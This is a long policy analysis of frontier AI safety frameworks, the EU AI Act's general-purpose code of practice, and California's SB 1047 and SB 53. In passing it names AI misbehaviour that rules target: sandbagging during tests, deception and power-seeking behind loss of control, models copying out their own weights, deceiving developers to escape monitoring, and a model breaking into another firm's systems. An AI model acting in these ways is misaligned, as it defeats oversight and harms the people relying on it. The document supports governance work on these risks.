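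Companies' promises to halt development when their safeguards are inadequate, the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, were also weak. No company scored above 50% on having a clear policy for this, and eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system whose risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not cross it if a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe.

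Stelling and colleagues conclude that this kind of wording makes it difficult to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate, or check afterwards whether it kept its word. For example, a company that says it "may" pause has kept its word whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues think the current frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

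The researchers also caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their benchmark, which they describe as aspirational, uses practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it does about a third of what it reasonably could.

A high score also doesn't show that a company is safe, because the researchers scored what companies wrote without checking whether the thresholds were sensible or whether anybody followed them. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document much like a system card), even though it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests at release. The final framework, published in August 2025, omitted these thresholds.

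Bengio and colleagues found uncertainty about how well safety measures prevent harm. The same uncertainty applies to safety frameworks, because nobody has yet shown that companies with better frameworks have safer models.

### Changes that companies did not announce

People can use a framework to hold a company to account only if they notice when the company rewrites it. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened some of their commitments in 2025 without a clear explanation. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has since measured how common such unexplained changes are.

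Zhu collected every public version of the 12 frameworks that could be found and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, how much the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, to see whether a reader would have learned of each material change from that alone.

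For eight of the 12 revisions the company had published an account. They contained 392 material changes:

- The accounts identified 140 of them (36%), including the direction of the change.
- They mentioned another 134 (34%) only vaguely, for example by naming the part of the framework that had changed without indicating how.
- They did not mention the remaining 118 (30%) at all.

Zhu's headline figure of 64% for "silent" changes combines the last two groups. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. It had promised in Seoul to publicly explain changes to its approach, so this looks like a fairly clear breach.

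Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If we count those as improvements, slightly less than half of all the changes were for the worse.

Some of the weakened commitments had been among the most specific. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It deleted the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party testing. Its list of 12 changes did not mention the removal. Until June 2026, xAI committed to deploying a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models' statements contradict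 their beliefs. That limit was very lax, but it was one of the few that an outsider could check. xAI replaced it with general language about acceptable risk.

In March 2025 Meta changed its framework without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only match the most advanced ones, although the Seoul commitments apply to models that "match or exceed" them. A year later Meta openly made a more important change. It had promised not to release a high-risk model, but now it would deploy one if safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level.

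Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code of practice specifies a review at least once a year. The legal minimum seems to have given Microsoft a reason to do less than it had volunteered to do.

Zhu also found that companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. But they were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change entirely, with 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones going unmentioned. This similarity weakens the case for concealment, and Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything.

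The exact percentages are uncertain. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu settled disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Rechecking reduced the share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all from 53% to 30%, because companies turned out to have hinted at many of them. The broader 64% figure barely changed, so it is more dependable, but it falls to 49% if one divides the text by section instead of by commitment.

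Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change and its direction. The EU's code and California's law already require some explanation when a framework changes, but a company can explain why it revised its framework without listing every change. A simpler partial remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest one.

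### Anthropic's promise to pause

That revision was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. The first version, from September 2023, was the earliest of all the frameworks. Its central promise was that Anthropic would stop scaling up its models or delay their release if its ability to build more powerful models grew faster than its ability to make them safe, whatever its competitors were doing.

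Anthropic had already softened its general promise in October 2024, replacing it with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this in the company's list of changes. Some firm commitments remained. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train another that was equally or more capable until the security was ready. It also kept a provision for deleting a model's weights.

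Version 3.0 replaced those commitments with a promise to delay development or deployment under narrow conditions. The promise applies only if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one. In that case, Anthropic will delay for as long as it needs to get a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead. Because several companies are releasing models of similar ability, these conditions may rarely be met.

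Anthropic publicly explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that it thought some risks needed action by the whole industry. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends that every developer do. A serious argument for this is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, less careful developers may produce the same dangerous models slightly later. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards.

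Stelling and colleagues report critics' concern that commitments that depend on competitors can weaken every company's standards. When one company relaxes its safeguards, the others can cite it to justify relaxing theirs. Every other company can also adopt Anthropic's reasoning, and if they all do, none will pause. The idea was already common. The previous version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without those safeguards. OpenAI has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in 2025.

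Opinions also differ on how open Anthropic was about the change. Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of a company properly explaining a weaker commitment, in contrast to xAI and Google DeepMind. Zhu is more critical, finding that Anthropic's account of about 14,000 words did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes and did not mention 27 of them at all. One of those 27 changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Both assessments seem right, since Anthropic explained its most important change at length but left readers to find many of the smaller ones.

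These clauses are all hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. The signers promised not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, and they made no exception for cases where competitors go ahead. They reserved the right to change how they meet the commitments, but a promise to stop only when ahead of competitors changes the commitment itself. A company could argue that it is free to define its own thresholds, and that a risk is tolerable if a rival's model already poses it. But then the most careless developer would determine how much risk is tolerable for every other company.

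## What does the EU code of practice require of AI developers?

Companies wrote their safety frameworks themselves and were free to weaken them. But in the European Union, developers of the most capable models also have a legal duty to test those models and reduce their risks. The AI Act states this duty in a few broad sentences, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains in much more detail how to fulfil it. Much of the code resembles the Seoul commitments, but companies that sign it must show their frameworks and test results to a regulator.

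### The duties in the AI Act

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives every such company four duties. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, including a description of how it trained and tested the model. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers who release a model under a free and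 open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four further duties for a company whose model has systemic risk. The company must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and mitigate risks of large-scale harm in the EU, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and adequately protect the model and its hardware against attack.

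The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Article 55 includes hardly any specific practices besides adversarial testing. It does not set out how long to test a model, who should do the testing, or how much security is "adequate".

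### Signing the code, or not signing

The code answers some of these questions. It is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Both articles let a company rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official technical standard covering the same duties. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities initially assume that it complies. The code gives a company less protection. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

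Companies that sign the code have a simpler relationship with the regulator, the European Commission, which focuses on whether they are following the code and trusts them more because they are open about their methods. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses these benefits for any chapter it leaves out. It can withdraw its signature at any time.

A company that does not sign the code must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects the company to report the measures it has taken and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's measures. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies.

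A company that rejects the code may therefore still have to measure itself against it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, draws a similar conclusion in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, based on requests the office sent in August 2026. Mätzler thinks the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

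The European Commission maintains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act, which is legally correct, since nobody has to sign it. But the Act's duties are so general that whoever fills in the details decides much of what they mean in practice.

### How the drafts changed

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, which began in July 2024. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, from industry, universities, civil society, copyright holders and national governments. They sent in over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops. The experts produced three drafts before the final version, which was due in May but came out on 10 July 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*.

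*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, 2025) describes a text made up of commitments, measures and key performance indicators (KPIs) for judging whether a company had done what it promised. In a large change to this structure, the final safety and security chapter has commitments and measures but no KPIs. Companies therefore have more freedom in how they comply, and the AI Office has fewer fixed criteria for checking whether they do.

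IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses and their customers pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but that the Commission refused at that stage.

Civil-society groups, by contrast, objected that the third draft, from March 2025, let companies choose whether to consider risks to fundamental rights. The final text partly meets this objection. When signers list the risks their models might pose, they must draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to democratic processes. But they don't have to conclude that any of these is a systemic risk, whereas they must treat four other risks as systemic. With so many submissions, it is hard to attribute any particular edit to one side's lobbying.

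### The transparency and copyright chapters

The first two chapters apply to all general-purpose models. Oliver and Bommasani's transparency chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has three measures: write the documentation, supply it to those entitled to it, and keep it accurate and secure. The chapter comes with a standard form for the documentation. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the form's main entries, including the model's architecture and size, its intended uses, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much energy and computation it used.

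The company must complete the form before release and keep it for at least ten years. The AI Office can ask for it, and companies that build on the model should normally get the information they need within 14 days. The code encourages companies to publish the documentation but doesn't require them to. This chapter requires only documentation, so a company could fill in the form correctly for a model with no safeguards.

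Under the copyright chapter, signers promise to collect only lawfully accessible material from the web, respect machine-readable requests not to use it, limit infringing outputs and deal with complaints from rights holders.

### The safety framework and the four risks

The safety and security chapter is much longer, with ten commitments, and applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

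The first is to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. The framework must set out tiers of risk and the safeguards the company will need at each one. It must also include an estimate, which companies rarely volunteer, of when the company will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of the framework within five business days of approving it. At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

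This commitment mainly requires the company to write a document, though the company also promises to do what it describes. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised much the same, but now at least one outsider can read the full text, including parts the company does not publish.

In the second commitment, companies promise to identify the systemic risks of each model. They can add risks of their own, but Samwald and colleagues specify four that every signer must assess:

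- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack far more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on power or water systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

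Loss of control is the risk most closely connected to alignment. Samwald and colleagues list misalignment with human intentions, deception and power-seeking among its possible causes. The companies' own frameworks largely neglected this risk. Companies that sign the code must now assess it, although they can still conclude that the risk is acceptable.

### How companies must test

The third commitment covers risk analysis and contains the most detailed rules on testing. For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

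Companies must run their tests "with high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues divide this into three qualities. A test has internal validity if its results are accurate in the test setting, which requires, for example, large enough samples and keeping the test questions out of the training data. It has external validity if the results are a good guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. It is reproducible if other people can repeat it and get consistent results.

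Testers must also make a serious effort to bring out the model's full capabilities, and must match the skill of the people who might misuse it. They must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected that it is being tested. They must also include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which could fill a gap because most companies' frameworks ignored unknown kinds of risk.

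The code sets requirements for the quality of tests but lets the company choose which tests to run. It mentions red-teaming only in a list of possible methods, although Article 55 of the AI Act makes adversarial testing compulsory.

The code is more concrete about resources. Testers should have relevant qualifications, such as a doctorate or three years' experience in the field. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that trained refusals don't hide a dangerous ability. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days of testing suitable for most risks and methods. A company that hired a red team for a few days would satisfy the wording of the White House pledge but would have trouble justifying that under the code.

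Besides testing by their own staff, signers must normally ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the company financially or take instructions from it about what to conclude. One of the two exceptions applies if the company searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anybody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

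The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must present no new way for the harm to happen. The existing model need not have gone through the code's full assessment if it was on the market before July 2025 and there is no reason to think it unsafe. The exception is a sensible way to avoid testing small variations of an old model, but it should be of little use for new frontier models, which are generally more capable than anything from 2025.

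After a model's release, the company must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. The code doesn't define how many evaluators are adequate. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

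### The meaning of "state of the art"

The framework, the tests and the estimates of risk must all be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what developers accept as the most effective approach at the time. If researchers have found a better method, a company therefore can't meet the higher standard just by testing its models as its rivals do.

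This requirement seems more likely than any other in the code to produce technical progress as well as lead companies to adopt similar procedures. It becomes stricter as research advances, without anyone having to amend the text. Samwald and colleagues also want to credit companies that invent new methods. In their view, if a company can show that another approach is at least as safe and more efficient, that approach should count as an advance that others might adopt.

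But the state of the art in a young field may not be very advanced. Risk analysis was weak even in the best company frameworks. The best existing test for loss of control might miss most of a model's relevant faults, and a company that used it would still comply with the code. The company also first decides which methods are state of the art, though it must be able to justify its choice to the AI Office.

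### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The fourth commitment is to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must take measures to make them acceptable. It can add safeguards, limit who has access, or withhold the model. Then it assesses the risks again. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to withdraw it.

This commitment requires a company to keep risk acceptable, but the company defines what is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must set measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how these tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors, such as a test that underestimates the model or a safeguard that someone bypasses. The code does not give a number for the margin or the acceptable risk.

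Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the wider system lets companies decide what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, without having to answer for these choices or disclose them as choices. The claim about disclosure seems too strong for companies that signed the code. They must tell the AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and how they decided to proceed, and keep track of their key decisions. But Martino Lena is right that the companies still make the choices, and the public may see very little of the reasoning.

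The commitment is nevertheless stricter than some of the companies' own policies. Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, a condition the code does not contain. A signatory that wanted to release a risky model because its rivals had released theirs would have to persuade the AI Office that the rivals' releases made the risk acceptable.

### Safeguards and security

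The fifth commitment concerns safeguards against harmful behaviour and misuse. The safeguards it lists, including alignment techniques, are optional examples. Companies might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its outputs, or release it first to a small group of vetted users. Samwald and colleagues also mention newer ideas, such as ways to stop a model from subverting its other safeguards.

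Companies must make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks, and must test that they are. The code sets no threshold for sufficient robustness, so one company might tolerate a jailbreak that works one time in 50 while another would not. The general standard for safeguards is also slightly lower than the one for testing. Safeguards must be "appropriate", and accepted best practice can meet that standard, although Samwald and colleagues expect that companies will often need the state of the art.

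Under the sixth commitment, on security, a company first decides which attackers it aims to keep out. These must include at least dishonest insiders and a group roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must plan for government-backed hackers only if it expects them to attack.

The code then lists dozens of techniques, including multi-factor authentication, encryption of the weights with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff who could access the weights, and a register of every place where the company stores a copy. A company can replace many of these with alternatives that serve the same purpose. It must also isolate models so that they can't copy their own weights out of the system.

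The security requirements come closest of any part of the chapter to prescribing particular techniques. Computer security is an older field than AI alignment, so the experts who wrote the code had established security methods to choose from, but no comparable list of methods that reliably make a model behave as intended.

A company does not have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The commitment also ends once the company publishes a model's weights, since they no longer need protection from theft. The commitments on risk still apply to that model, and the company has to consider attacks that remove its safeguards.

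### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

Under the seventh commitment, the company sends the AI Office a "model report" on each new model. The report resembles a system card but has stricter requirements. It must justify releasing the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. It must also compare the model's risks with and without safeguards, state the safeguards' limitations, and describe how the company intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should prioritize and which requests it should refuse.

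The random samples make it harder for a company to show only its best results, and the AI Office can ask for more of them. Still, the company runs most of the tests and writes the report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build up its ability to verify them.

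The eighth commitment covers how a company divides responsibility for risk. A committee of the board or another independent body should oversee risk management. The executives who run research and products should manage the risks they create, and a separate executive with no responsibility for those activities should monitor how well they do it. Someone else should check the whole arrangement and report to the board. A company that sets up these four roles properly is presumed to meet this part of the commitment. It must also give the people in them enough money, staff, information and computing power, and must not punish employees who report risks to the authorities.

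These requirements apply to the organisation, not the model. Companies could largely meet them by copying banks, but the details need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also provides a checklist for defining responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification.

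The ninth commitment is to report serious incidents. The time limit runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

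The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. This commitment only requires reports, but they could help others improve their safeguards if the AI Office shares the lessons.

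The tenth commitment is to keep records and, in some cases, to inform the public. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The code requires less public reporting than the White House commitments, under which companies promised a public report on every significant new model.

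### One model from start to finish

Suppose a company that has signed the code realises on Monday 1 March 2027 that the model it is about to train will need more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It does so on 15 March and doesn't argue that the model is an exception.

The company then has four weeks, until 12 April, to approve a framework that covers the model. It approves one on the last day and sends it to the AI Office by 19 April. The framework has several tiers of biological risk. A model reaches the second tier if it can give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. None of the company's earlier models has reached this tier.

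During training, the company runs quick automated tests each time the computation used doubles, a trigger point that it chose itself and justified in the framework. In May the model does better on the biology tests than expected, so the company begins a full assessment and advertises for outside evaluators. The evaluators spend 20 business days in July with a version that never refuses a request and conclude that the model has reached the second tier.

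By its own criteria, the company can't yet release the model. It trains the model to refuse dangerous biological questions, adds an output filter and asks testers to attack both. The testers find several jailbreaks. The company fixes those it can, repeats the assessment and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. A more cautious company might have decided to wait given the same results, and both would have followed the code.

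The model goes on sale on 1 September. By then the company has completed the transparency form and sent the model report. If it had needed more time for the report, and the AI Office thought it was acting in good faith, it could have sent a shorter version on time and the rest within 15 business days, by 22 September. It would not have had to wait for the AI Office's approval in either case.

On 10 October the company learns that criminals have used the model in a serious cyberattack, so it must report the incident by 15 October. If the attack undermines its reasons for thinking the model safe, it must also reassess the risks and update the model report. Even without an incident, it must generally send the AI Office a new report every six months while the model remains among its most capable, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable successor is due in less than a month.

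### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission had listed 28 companies in April. One had since been added and eight were no longer listed, none of them a well-known developer of frontier models. The Commission considers that most of the companies with duties for the most advanced models have signed.

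The Commission mainly encouraged developers to sign the code by offering them less paperwork and more legal certainty. When Google announced that it would sign, it still warned that the Act and the code might slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it agreed to write one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office. The public might still see only a summary, or nothing.

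xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would damage innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", in a post quoted in Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication of the first*. He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu.

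Meta has a point about the level of detail. The Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, while the code includes periodic tests of employees' integrity. But a developer that finds a measure excessive can decline to sign the code and defend a different measure. If Meta offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must still meet all the duties in Article 55 and convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

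## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Three states have passed laws on frontier models, all much less detailed than the EU code. California passed the first, after an earlier, tougher bill failed.

### The bill that the governor vetoed

The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an official analysis of the bill that succeeded it, describes what SB 1047 would have required of developers.

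Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against cyberattacks and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor, using standards set by a new state board, would have checked that the developer complied. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

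Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model for something risky, so a large model would have faced strict rules even for simple tasks. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

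He then asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. Their report of June 2025 focused on transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It cited as one precedent the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. AI developers similarly know more than anyone else about the risks of their models, and the experts wanted policymakers to have access to that knowledge.

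### What SB 53 left out

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based a second bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's complaint about regulating models by their size applies equally to it. But it requires far less of companies above the threshold. Wiener dropped the state board, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement and the penalties for harm that a model causes.

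An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. They also let companies keep their assessments of models used internally out of public view. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

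### Who must comply with SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer has many more duties if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

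Revenue is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a company's models might be, because a start-up that had spent billions of dollars on training but sold little would count as small. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The law covers catastrophic risk, with the same minimum casualties and damage as the Illinois act. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of three ways. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover bias or loss of privacy, which were on the White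 House's list in 2023.

### The published framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company will apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the response to incidents. The requirement that comes closest to addressing alignment is that the framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, such as a model getting around the people or systems that oversee it.

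SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each matter, which leaves the content almost entirely up to the company. The Assembly committee reads it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, but not to meet any particular standard. On that reading, a company could comply by writing that it rarely uses outside assessors.

The law adds to the Seoul commitments a penalty for companies that break their own promises. As a side effect, it gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague. A company that promises at least four weeks of testing by outside experts for every new model breaks the law if it once allows them only three, whereas a company that promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate and never hires anyone has probably complied. The first company could make its promise vaguer at any time, provided that it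 publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

### Reports on new models and on internal use

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report would be quick to write, since it contains little more than contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

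A large developer must add to its report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outsiders took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. As in Illinois, a system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

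These reports would miss a model that a company uses for months without releasing it. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

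### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year.

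Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

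The last category does not require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The other three are so narrow that a company whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. Under the EU code, it would have five days to report it. If a model broke into another firm's computers, as an OpenAI model did to Hugging Face in 2026, the incident might also fall outside all four categories if nobody was injured and the model did not deceive its developer.

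SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company, update the person who made the report every month and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

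But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. They do not cover contractors. An engineer in another department who noticed that a safety test had never taken place would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, misleads people about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For OpenAI or Google the amount is trivial, though losing such a case might hurt their reputation. The penalty clause does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must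 report the same incidents.

### Trust but verify

SB 53 counts as management-based regulation because each large developer must follow a risk plan that it writes itself. It also requires disclosure through transparency reports. Legislators declared in the act that they intended to increase transparency, but that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". SB 1047 would have required some of that care.

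The expert group called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the basis for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

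This is a sensible response to the ignorance Newsom complained about, because it leaves companies free to look for better safeguards. The state can also use published frameworks to compare different methods, although it learns much less from a framework that contains only generalities.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. It does not require state inspectors to test models, and the legislature removed its audit requirement. The state mostly receives summaries written by the companies. The attorney general can sue over a false summary but must first learn that it is false, most likely from an employee in the fairly small group that the whistleblower rules protect.

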